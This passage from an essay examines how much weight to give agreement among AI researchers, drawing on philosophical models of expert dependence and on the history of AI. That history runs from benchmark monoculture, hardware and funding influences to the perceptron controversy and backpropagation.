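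P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is as accurate as X and reached his opinion separately, the second ratio is also 5. The odds become 25 to 1, and her confidence rises to 96%. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1. The ratio is then 1, and her confidence stays at 83%, no matter how many disciples X has.

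Y doesn't have to copy X every time for this to happen. If he adopts 40% of X's true opinions and 40% of X's false ones, the second ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If Y instead copies X half the time and otherwise works the question out for himself, as accurately as X does, the second ratio is 11/7, and Y's agreement raises the novice's confidence from 83% to 89%.

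Two good experts will often agree because both are usually right, and this doesn't make the second opinion worthless. Its value depends on *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is fixed, knowing one opinion tells you nothing more about the other. Goldman shows that partial conditional independence is enough for the second expert to add something. He might have run his own experiment, or he might have heard the first expert's reasons and looked for faults that the first had missed. Either way, he had a chance of rejecting the hypothesis if it was false.

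The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent until she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same person or group. He also argued that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, that would be no reason to trust them over the biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

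### A premise that the whole field shares

Critics of AI research object that every expert starts from the same premise, even if each reasons carefully and without copying the others. A simple model shows how much difference a shared premise makes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the premise is sound. Each expert has an 80% chance of answering a given question correctly if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. In either case, the experts make their mistakes independently.

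A single expert is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, as in the example of Condorcet's theorem above. But a majority of these experts behaves very differently:

| Number of experts | Majority right if the premise is sound | Majority right if it is unsound | Majority right overall | Overall, if experts were fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 83% | 84% |
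| 11 | 99% | 8% | 90% | 97% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 90% | almost 100% |

The first few experts help a lot because they correct one another's individual mistakes. With 101 experts, the majority is almost certainly right unless the premise is unsound. The chance of that is 10% however many people vote, so adding more experts won't raise the majority's chance of being right above about 90%. If the premise is unsound, adding experts makes the majority less reliable, since each of them is more likely to be wrong than right.

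The ceiling depends on that last condition. If an unsound premise reduced each expert's accuracy only to 60%, a majority of 101 would still be right about 98% of the time in the unsound case, and more than 99% of the time overall. A critic must therefore show both that AI researchers share a false premise and that it makes them less accurate than a coin toss on the question at issue. A false belief about scaling could easily make them that inaccurate when they forecast what the next, larger model will be able to do. It is less clear that it would do so when they judge whether anyone will ever build AGI, since other methods might work.

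The size of the majority may also help show whether it is right. In the model, about 80% of the experts agree on the right answer if the premise is sound, and about 70% agree on the wrong one if it isn't. If 101 experts split 81 to 20, the majority is right with a probability of about 99%. But if they split 71 to 30, the probability is only 38%, so the minority is more likely to be right. (This assumes that either answer was equally likely beforehand.) In practice nobody knows these percentages, so nobody can do this calculation. If an unsound premise reduced accuracy to 20%, both cases would produce the same split, and the size of the majority wouldn't help tell them apart.

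### Millions of chicken-sexers

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives a purer case, in which nobody misapplies their method. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge it by how it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time. A chicken walks past, and Dawn says it is female, while the millions say it is male.

An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because one method has gone wrong and she has no reason to suspect either more than the other. Without Dawn's answer, she should be 90% confident that the chicken is male. Hearing from a second person who uses the strut method shouldn't make her more confident, since everyone who uses it will give the same answer.

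The millions may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. Barnett concludes that one opinion depends on another, in the sense that matters here, if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second. If she could have predicted it with certainty, the two opinions count as one.

This is a good argument against dismissing a critic just because she is outnumbered. But Dawn gets equal weight only because her method is known to be as good as the other one. If it were right only 60% of the time, and the two methods went wrong independently, the probability that the chicken is male would be about 86%. AI researchers have a track record, though a mixed one. A philosophical argument that minds aren't computers has no comparable success rate, so nobody knows whether the philosopher is more like the Dawn who is right 90% of the time or the one who is right 60% of the time.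 Likewise, ten philosophers who reject the computational premise because of the same argument from Gödel's theorem count for little more than one.

Barnett also describes the opposite case, in which agreement is worth *more* than it would be between independent experts. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six, but their skills are complementary, so they are never both wrong. If they agree, they must be right. Real experts are never that complementary, but people with very different weaknesses come closer than people with the same training. So the agreement about LLMs between critics as different as Sutton and Deutsch is some evidence that they are right.

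### When a minority should win

Going by the majority can be a mistake even when the experts are equally good and fully independent. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, imagines three lookouts watching for sharks from three hills on an island. There is a 10% chance of sharks in the water. If there are sharks, each lookout independently has a 5% chance of seeing a fin. If there aren't, nobody sees one. One lookout reports a fin and the other two report nothing.

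A majority vote of the three lookouts would wrongly conclude that there are no sharks. The one who saw a fin has proof that there are, while the two who saw nothing have only weak evidence against it, because lookouts usually see nothing whether or not sharks are present. If all three had seen nothing, the chance of sharks would have fallen only from 10% to 8.7%.

The example still works if fin sightings are fallible. If each lookout mistook a wave for a fin once in a thousand times when there were no sharks, one sighting and two reports of no fin would still make sharks about 83% likely. Lahno proves more generally that whenever a "yes" carries more weight than a "no", there is some number *n* for which *n* experts saying yes outweigh *n* + 1 saying no. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that an expert is equally reliable whichever answer is correct.

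Similarly, when mathematicians checked Kempe's proof about map colouring, the one who found the mistake outweighed all those who had missed it. A critic of AI research could win in the same way, by pointing to a specific error that others can verify. Being in the minority isn't enough, and neither is saying that the majority hasn't looked. Lahno's result can also count against the critics, because one machine that does something outweighs any number of people who have failed to see how a machine could do it.

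### Followers who choose whom to follow

The philosopher David Coady thinks that Goldman gives too little weight to the opinions of followers. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he rejects what he calls the non-independence principle, that people whose opinions depend entirely on one another should count only once. He says that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. His main example, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is people who accept a weather forecast because they know that the forecaster has a good record. These people may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology.

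To illustrate his point, suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser. If she otherwise thinks frost is as likely as not, his forecast of frost should make her 70% confident of it. She then learns that her neighbour has accepted the forecast. The neighbour knows nothing about weather, but he accepts 80% of good forecasters' predictions and only 20% of guessers'. Her confidence should rise to 82%.

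So Coady is right that a follower can add evidence, but this doesn't refute Goldman's mathematics. The neighbour is more likely to accept a forecast from someone who is usually right, so he is more likely to accept a true forecast than a false one. His ratio is therefore above 1, and he isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Even a million such neighbours could only convince the novice that the forecaster is good, and a good forecaster is right only 90% of the time. Investors who trust AI researchers because those researchers have succeeded before are in the same position. Their trust is some evidence that the researchers are competent, but it isn't a separate check on the researchers' assumptions.

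The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. She distinguishes a follower who parrots a source from one who relies on it *autonomously*, by judging how reliable it is, watching for contrary evidence and comparing its claims with what he already knows. She argues that an autonomous follower adds support even if his belief rests entirely on the source.

Barnett argues that the value of agreement depends on what the checking could have led to. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam and then checks it. Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, their agreement raises an onlooker's confidence from 83% to 91%. If his checking never leads him to change an answer, it stays at 83%. If the onlooker already knows that Chad has looked into Beth's reliability and judged her reliable, that judgment is evidence,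 but his copying her answer afterwards adds nothing.

This seems to me the right way to settle most of the dispute, because it explains why Lackey's careful follower is useful without giving every careful person a separate vote. Each of the millions of chicken-sexers could have tested the strut method thoroughly and have excellent reasons for using it, and together they would still count as one vote. A check adds evidence about a particular answer only if it could have exposed a mistake in that answer. An AI researcher who reviews another's paper may well find a bug in the code or a flaw in the statistics, but if they both assume that benchmark scores measure intelligence, her review won't expose a mistake in that assumption.

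### Experts who think for themselves

One possible solution is for experts to make up their own minds. Dellsén defends this ideal in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* because agreement among people who have each judged the evidence for themselves gives everyone else a better guide to the truth. An expert who defers to equally good colleagues may still be right just as often as one who doesn't.

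He allows experts to take their colleagues' views into account in private. A doctor who gives a second opinion is supposed to set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, but she may still consider that diagnosis when deciding what she believes. He also doesn't object to experts persuading one another with arguments, since someone who examines an argument and accepts it has still used her own judgement.

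Dellsén offers a proof that agreement in a more autonomous group is more reliable, other things being equal. A group is more autonomous, in this sense, when its experts' verdicts are less probabilistically dependent on one another. The proof holds constant across groups how likely each expert is to accept the claim and how likely the whole group is to agree on it when it is true.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that the case for trusting agreement among dependent experts less rests almost entirely on the assumption that they agree on truths no more often than independent experts do. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under that assumption their extra agreement must be on falsehoods.

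Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. An autonomous pair of experts both accept it 40% of the time, and a more dependent pair both accept it 45% of the time. If each pair accepts it 70% of the time when it is true, then the autonomous pair accepts it 10% of the time when it is false, and the dependent pair 20%. The claim is then 88% likely to be true if the autonomous pair accepts it, but only 78% likely if the dependent pair does. If each pair instead accepts it 10% of the time when it is false, the dependent pair's agreement is slightly stronger evidence, making the claim 89% likely rather than 88%. We can't tell from probability theory alone which assumption is more realistic.

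Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, but for a different reason. Experts with different skills and background knowledge can criticize a claim from different directions, and they lose this benefit if they defer to one another. Ten identical experts who each decide alone are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. It is better for AI researchers to think for themselves than to follow a guru, but their independence won't reveal a mistake that their common training has taught them all to make.

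### How likely the premise is

The model assumed a 90% chance that the field's premise was sound, and none of this mathematics can test that assumption. With 99%, a large majority would be right 99% of the time, and with 50% it would do no better than a coin toss. Dreyfus and Minsky could have accepted the whole calculation and still disagreed about AI, because they would have started with different probabilities.

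Polling researchers on the premise itself doesn't remove the difficulty. If they accept it because they all learned it from the same teachers, their agreement is worth about as much as the teachers' opinion. It is worth much more if many of them had good reasons to doubt the premise and came to accept it after trying to do without it. We have to learn which is closer to the truth from the history and sociology of the field, not from probability theory.

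Experimental results can raise the ceiling when further opinions can't. Suppose an experiment has an 80% chance of working if the premise is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. If it works, the odds that the premise is sound rise from 9 to 1 to 24 to 1, or 96%, and the reliability of a large majority rises too. If it fails, the odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, or 72%. An experiment can only provide this kind of evidence if the two sides expect different results from it. A new benchmark record can't support the behavioural premise in this way, because someone who denies that benchmarks measure intelligence may have expected the record too.

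## How independent AI researchers are of one another

In the 1960s, AI researchers pursued different methods. John McCarthy at Stanford wanted machines to reason by formal logic, Marvin Minsky at MIT expected intelligence to emerge from many simple parts working together, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell was training early neural networks. Today nearly all of their successors train neural networks, and most use the same design. Their agreement is strong evidence for this approach if each of them assessed the options and chose separately, but much weaker evidence if one funder, one kind of chip or one way of measuring progress pushed them all in the same direction, for the reasons Goldman and Barnett gave.

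### How benchmarks took over

Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the change. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and tracked five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They divide the history into three periods.

The early field of AI had several independent schools, but nothing like hundreds of independent researchers. Until 1987, researchers had many theories but no agreed way to compare them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave large grants to a few leading figures and let them decide how to spend the money. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, later recalled that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were "in" and other people were out. DARPA's managers often couldn't judge the work themselves,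 so they watched the speakers at meetings for signs of confidence or nervousness, according to a history the agency commissioned.

Expert systems performed worse than promised, and funding ran out. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team would run its program on previously unheard recordings. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a program built on hand-written rules faced one that used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recorded speech how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, and the next year it beat the rule-based one easily.

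Benchmarks modelled on these contests spread to the rest of the field. Researchers could use them to settle disputes between methods that years of argument had not resolved, but the benchmarks measured only accuracy. In the 1990s journals still considered other qualities, such as how many examples a program needed to learn from, and several families of methods were popular at different times. Over time, a record score became almost a requirement for publishing at the main venues.

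The third period began in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a contest to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was almost the same as that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but AlexNet had 60 million weights instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied, while the number on the other methods stayed about level. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", like a farm that grows a single crop. When researchers need a record score to publish, their safest plan is to improve the current record-holder slightly.

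The later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other. Large networks excelled at accuracy, which benchmarks rewarded. They were also so hard to understand that reviewers had little except accuracy to judge them by. A separate account, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), agrees that DARPA's authority and money helped move the field from symbolic methods to machine learning.

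Koch and Peterson credit the monoculture with AI's fastest progress, allow that it may be bringing general AI closer, and don't conclude that the field took a wrong turn. Their publication counts are also less worrying than they first look. If output on the other methods stayed level, the people who could offer a second opinion are still there, but as a small share of a much bigger field. Their opinions are no less independent because more people now use the dominant method.

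### Chips, software and the cost of changing course

Benchmarks are only part of the explanation. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors are slow at this, but graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, can do many multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

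Symbolic AI had earlier benefited from suiting the available programming languages. For decades most AI researchers used LISP or Prolog, which are good for logic but awkward for neural networks. Today's chips may be holding back other ideas. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialized chips most researchers now use. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years, so few companies will do it for an unproven idea. Hooker admits it is hard to know how any idea would have fared on different hardware.

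A defender of scaling can accept nearly all of this. If Sutton's bitter lesson is right, a method is good in large part because it suits the available chips, but that doesn't show that today's chips are the best ones to build.

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe a second narrowing, among neural networks. The transformer began as a design for translation, and within a few years it also led the main benchmarks for classifying images and recognizing speech. One benefit is that someone who works on images can now read a paper about language and borrow its techniques. But the narrowing also made other approaches harder to try, because researchers' software, skills and hunches all fit neural networks. Anyone who prefers another method has to rebuild much of that before she can compete.

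High scores can also hide what is doing the work. Part of the transformer's success with images came from engineering improvements that suit older networks too, and once researchers added them, an older design became competitive again. In metric learning, which trains programs to judge how alike two things are, more than ten years of apparent progress mostly vanished when researchers allowed for the growth in computing power. (A believer in scaling might be quite pleased with that result.)

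Fishman and Hancox-Li worry most about losing a way to check answers. If two very different methods agree, their answer is more trustworthy, even if nobody knows which method is better. But this check requires a second method good enough to be worth consulting.

### How far research topics have narrowed

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were. The variety of papers had stopped growing, even though their number was rising very fast. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than university papers and had more influence.

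*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, while papers in mathematics and physics didn't. The trend started well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues think computer scientists are converging on deep learning and generative AI.

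That is probably right, but it doesn't show that AI research itself has become less varied, because the figures cover all of computer science. Suppose AI papers grew from 30% of the total to 60%. The chance that two random papers are both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%, so the average pair would look more alike even if AI research were as varied as before.

The rise of LLMs was much more sudden. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that five top conferences had fewer than 340 papers a year on language models up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025, out of 19,800. About four in five of the 2025 papers were still on something else, though most of those probably used neural networks too.

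Separate communities are also merging. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that researchers who work on language used to publish about 80% of their papers at their own conferences. By 2025 that share had fallen to 63%, while the share going to general machine learning conferences had risen from about 4% to 31%. One reason this matters is that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, came out of work on translation, in a community that had kept its own standards for decades. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026) makes this point and argues that a field with a single standard will throw away ideas whose use nobody can see yet.

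### Who pays and who owns the computers

Few papers at leading AI conferences acknowledge industry funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten such conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. These figures probably understate the role of companies, since company employees have little reason to list their employer as a funder.

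The study also looked for an echo chamber. Industry-funded papers showed a preference of only about 2% for citing other industry-funded papers. Their influence on everyone else was more striking, as 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers.

Industry has a far stronger hold on the most capable systems. Companies now make over 90% of notable AI models and increasingly withhold the training code and the size of the training data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, against a little over $6 billion from the US government. University researchers can therefore study a leading model's answers but usually can't repeat its training. Dataset creation is concentrated too, with about 12 of some 400 institutions responsible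 for the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning, according to an interview published by AIhub.

Companies sometimes pay for the tests as well. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which its models later did well, and that the funding stayed secret until OpenAI had announced o3. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This is a good reason to put more weight on new proofs, which anyone with the right software can check, than on benchmark scores, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

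### Who joins the laboratories

Members of a group can agree even if none of them has influenced another. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 new graduates expect to see AGI in their working lives. One in five of them joins a laboratory trying to build it, compared with one in twenty of the rest. The laboratories then hire 80 people who expect AGI and 30 who don't, so 73% of their new staff expect it, compared with 40% of the graduates. A poll of the laboratories alone would therefore overstate how many informed people expect AGI, even if each of the 110 had thought the question through alone.

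People leave selectively too. When LeCun left Meta, the average opinion of LLMs there presumably rose without anybody changing their mind.

It is hard to say how strong this effect is. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry, but nobody seems to have tested whether those who move believed in AGI beforehand. They may just want better pay and bigger computers. The surveys and interviews suggest that laboratory staff expect more from AI than academics do, but this has at least two other possible explanations. People may come to believe in a project after joining it, especially if they own shares in it. They may also know more, as OpenAI's staff did about the company's falling loss before it published the figures. Separating these explanations would require asking doctoral students for their forecasts before their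 first job and again some years later.

Critics are self-selected too. A philosopher who became convinced that computers can think would probably stop writing books against the idea, so the people who still write them are the ones who weren't convinced. Critics also have careers and audiences to protect. Marcus is best known for his opposition to scaling, and LeCun runs a company whose value depends on LLMs falling short. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but an outsider can't treat them as neutral.

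The field also does not exclude its critics. Lotfi and colleagues published their attack on benchmark culture at one of the main machine learning conferences. One of the co-authors, Peter Norvig, works at Google and co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

### Whether convergence is just success

Researchers also converge when a method works. Symbolic AI faded despite having most of the money and the best-known researchers for thirty years. In the 1980s, DARPA planned to spend a billion dollars on a computing programme that included it. Rule-based programs lost the speech contests to rivals tested on the same recordings.

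This is a strong reply, but an example from Klinger and colleagues illustrates its limit. For most of a century nearly all cars had combustion engines, although early carmakers had also built electric and steam-powered ones. The combustion engine's dominance showed that it worked very well, but not that electric cars were a dead end. Similarly, the convergence on neural networks is good evidence for them but rather poor evidence against methods that few people have tried on a large scale.

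Some of those methods are now well funded. LeCun's company has raised over a billion dollars for world models, though that is still small compared with what the largest companies spend. Khanbayov and Kurban list world models among the topics that may be about to surge, but only 27% of the topics their method picked out in the past went on to do so. LeCun's world models are also neural networks, so if they beat LLMs, that will settle an argument among people who already agree about a great deal.

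Benchmarks can also protect a minority. Neural network researchers were outsiders in 2012, but they could win on a benchmark without first persuading anyone by argument. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a test that everyone understood. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) relates that LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded their own conference in 2013. In 2025 it accepted 3,703 papers.

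A critic with a better method could do the same today if its advantages show up in the benchmark score. They don't always, and some years before AlexNet, benchmarks had helped turn the field away from neural networks. Competing also costs more now than it did for AlexNet's makers, who needed only two graphics cards.

### What the rankings are good for

Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of the critics' complaints about benchmarks, including that benchmarks favour big companies, but he argues that they have still ranked models reliably. A network's exact score changes from one set of pictures to another, but the order of the networks mostly doesn't. Those that did best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, also tended to do best on ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different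 as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) questions how stable rankings are, citing evidence that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. Hardt himself doesn't think the stability of earlier rankings extends to LLMs. One problem is contamination, and he suggests giving every model the same practice material before testing it.

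Another problem is that LLM benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position across five tasks, and model A beats model B on three of them. A leads, with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on those three tasks but lands between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

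Even the reliable rankings compare neural networks with other neural networks. Finding that one network labels photographs better than another doesn't show that labelling photographs is a step toward general intelligence.

### Which premises the evidence affects

Shared influences on researchers matter most for the scaling premise, because judging whether scaling is the main route to AGI requires a fair comparison with other routes. Chips, software and publishing habits have favoured neural networks, so the lack of a successful rival is weaker evidence for scaling than it seems.

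But what researchers work on is a poor guide to what they believe. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would produce AGI, even as papers on LLMs were multiplying. If working in a field dominated by LLMs made people believe in scaling, most respondents should have said the opposite. A scientist at Apple gave Koch and Peterson a simpler explanation for the focus on LLMs: adding data and computing power is "the path of least resistance" because it reliably improves the score. A researcher can do that for years without thinking it will lead to AGI. The number of LLM papers therefore doesn't prove groupthink or show that thousands of researchers believe in scaling, and the case for scaling has to rest on results.

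The behavioural premise is affected too. AI researchers started relying on benchmarks because DARPA wanted to see a return on its money, and because benchmarks let everyone stop arguing about what intelligence is without settling the question. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 LLM benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured, or on none. The field's reliance on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure intelligence, and many of the people who use benchmarks don't claim that the scores do. François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that "we're not doing science here", only engineering.

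The computational premise is older than any of these pressures. The conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence appears in the proposal for the 1956 workshop that founded the field. McCarthy, Minsky and Rosenblatt all worked on roughly that assumption while disagreeing about how to build such a machine, so neither benchmarks nor graphics chips can explain why AI researchers hold it. Self-selection might explain it, because someone who thinks the conjecture is false is unlikely to spend a career on it. A poll of AI researchers is therefore a bad way to settle whether the premise is true. But the main arguments for it come from mathematics, physics and philosophy, and a reader can assess them without relying on AI researchers.

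## When AI's own experts were wrong about neural networks

From about 1970 until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought neural networks, which nearly everyone in the field now uses, were a dead end. This is the closest precedent for what the critics allege, because the field's leaders misjudged a method that some of them had studied for years. How strongly it supports the critics' case depends on whether those leaders had good reasons at the time and on how the dissenters eventually proved them wrong.

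### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt called his network the perceptron. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes the first version, the Mark I, as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed wires connected each of 512 detector units to at most 40 sensors, and the detectors fed eight output units. Training changed only the weights between the detectors and the outputs.

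An output unit adds up evidence. If each input *x* is 1 (on) or 0 (off) and has a weight *w*, the unit outputs 1 when the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > t

With two inputs, two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes "and", because the total exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are on. To train a unit, Rosenblatt showed it examples. If it wrongly output 0, his rule slightly raised the weights of the inputs that were on and lowered the threshold. If it wrongly output 1, the rule did the reverse. He claimed that if any weights get every example right, this rule will find such weights after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem.

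The theorem is no help when no such weights exist. The standard example is "exclusive-or", which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit that computed it would have to meet four conditions:

- Neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on: w₁ > t
- Only the second on: w₂ > t
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first condition means t isn't negative, so 2t is at least t, and w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no single unit can compute exclusive-or, however long anyone trains it.

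One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and connects to the output with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. One input alone gives a total of 1, so the output turns on. Both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off.

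Researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks years before the famous book about them. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based on published work, letters and interviews with some of the people involved, cites a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins illustrated these limits with exclusive-or. Hawkins added that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the layers in between.

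### A theorem and a guess

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert, a mathematician, set out to find exactly what such machines can and can't do. Their main results are about how much of a picture each of a perceptron's detectors has to cover, although people often say that the book killed neural networks by showing that they can't compute exclusive-or. They asked this because the perceptrons in the book have a layer of fixed detectors, like the Mark I, and a detector connected to both inputs can compute exclusive-or by itself.

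A perceptron is supposed to combine small pieces of local evidence, but it can't answer some simple questions that way. To tell whether the number of black points in a picture is odd or even, at least one detector must cover the whole picture. To tell whether a figure on a grid of 100 by 100 points is all in one piece, some detectors must cover many hundreds of points each.

Their easiest proof concerns detectors that each cover only a small patch. It uses a figure much longer than a patch, with two versions of each end. The figure is in one piece when exactly one end is in its second version, and in separate pieces otherwise. If both ends start in their first version, changing either end alone must push the total above the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so changing both adds the two increases together, which pushes the total even higher. The perceptron then wrongly classifies the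 figure as a single piece. This is the exclusive-or proof again, with the ends of the figure as the two inputs.

These theorems are still true. However, the book made only a few remarks about networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Olazaran quotes the important one, in which Minsky and Papert called it a research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They presented the judgement as a guess, and it was wrong.

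Many readers treated the guess as part of the proof. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people had read the book as proving that neural networks were dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He blamed a habit in AI of judging every mechanism as universally good or bad. But he also admitted that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the approach. He acknowledged that there was "some hostility" behind the book, and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money going to projects they saw as misguided. Minsky had sounded prouder in 1981, when he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those".

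In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon defended symbolic AI, the rival approach to neural networks, partly by citing "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence works. There were few competitors by then because the field had given up on neural networks, the main alternative.

### Why the researchers had already left

Minsky overstated his book's influence, because two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks before it came out. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow had a good rule for training one layer and wanted a rule for two layers. He told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". In the mid-1960s he began using his one-layer rule in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, and other engineers later used it in modems.

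The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran short of money and ideas at about the same time. Its leader, Charles Rosen, recalled, "It was getting harder to do a little more each time." The group hired one of Minsky's students to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began building a robot called Shakey. Rosen needed up to two years to persuade ARPA (now DARPA) to pay for it, because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

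Rosenblatt continued his research with very little money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but its money went to centres of symbolic AI. Rosenblatt had been involved in a peace movement and never got a security clearance. Marvin Denicoff of the Navy office was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

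The one substantial reply from his side was a 1970 review by his colleague David Block. Block pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, so a model of human perception needn't be able to. He also said that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, since perceptron researchers were mainly interested in networks with several layers. He was right about that, but he had no method for training such networks.

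In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran concludes that nothing in *Perceptrons* was compelling in itself, and that symbolic AI won because it had more allies, including funders, universities and the digital computer. He argues that the official history, in which researchers had no choice but to abandon neural networks, was a result of symbolic AI becoming the established approach. His account explains well why so few people kept looking for a training method. But his interviews show that the technical failure mattered too. Widrow and Rosen had good reason to want neural networks to succeed, and they left because they were stuck. That was good evidence that the problem was hard, but not that it was unsolvable.

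### The missing training method

Rosenblatt's rule corrects an output unit by comparing its output with the right answer. Hidden units have no right answers to compare with, so the rule provides no way to tell which of them caused a mistake. Changing the weights slightly doesn't reveal this either, because a unit with a sharp threshold usually gives the same output after a small change.

The solution was to replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. If *s* is a unit's weighted sum minus its threshold, its output is now:

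o = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Any small change in a weight now changes the output slightly. The slope of the curve, which is o(1 − o), says by how much. Backpropagation uses these slopes to calculate a correction for every unit, working backwards from the output:

- Correction for an output unit = (right answer − o) × o(1 − o)
- Correction for a hidden unit = output unit's correction × connecting weight × h(1 − h), where *h* is the hidden unit's output

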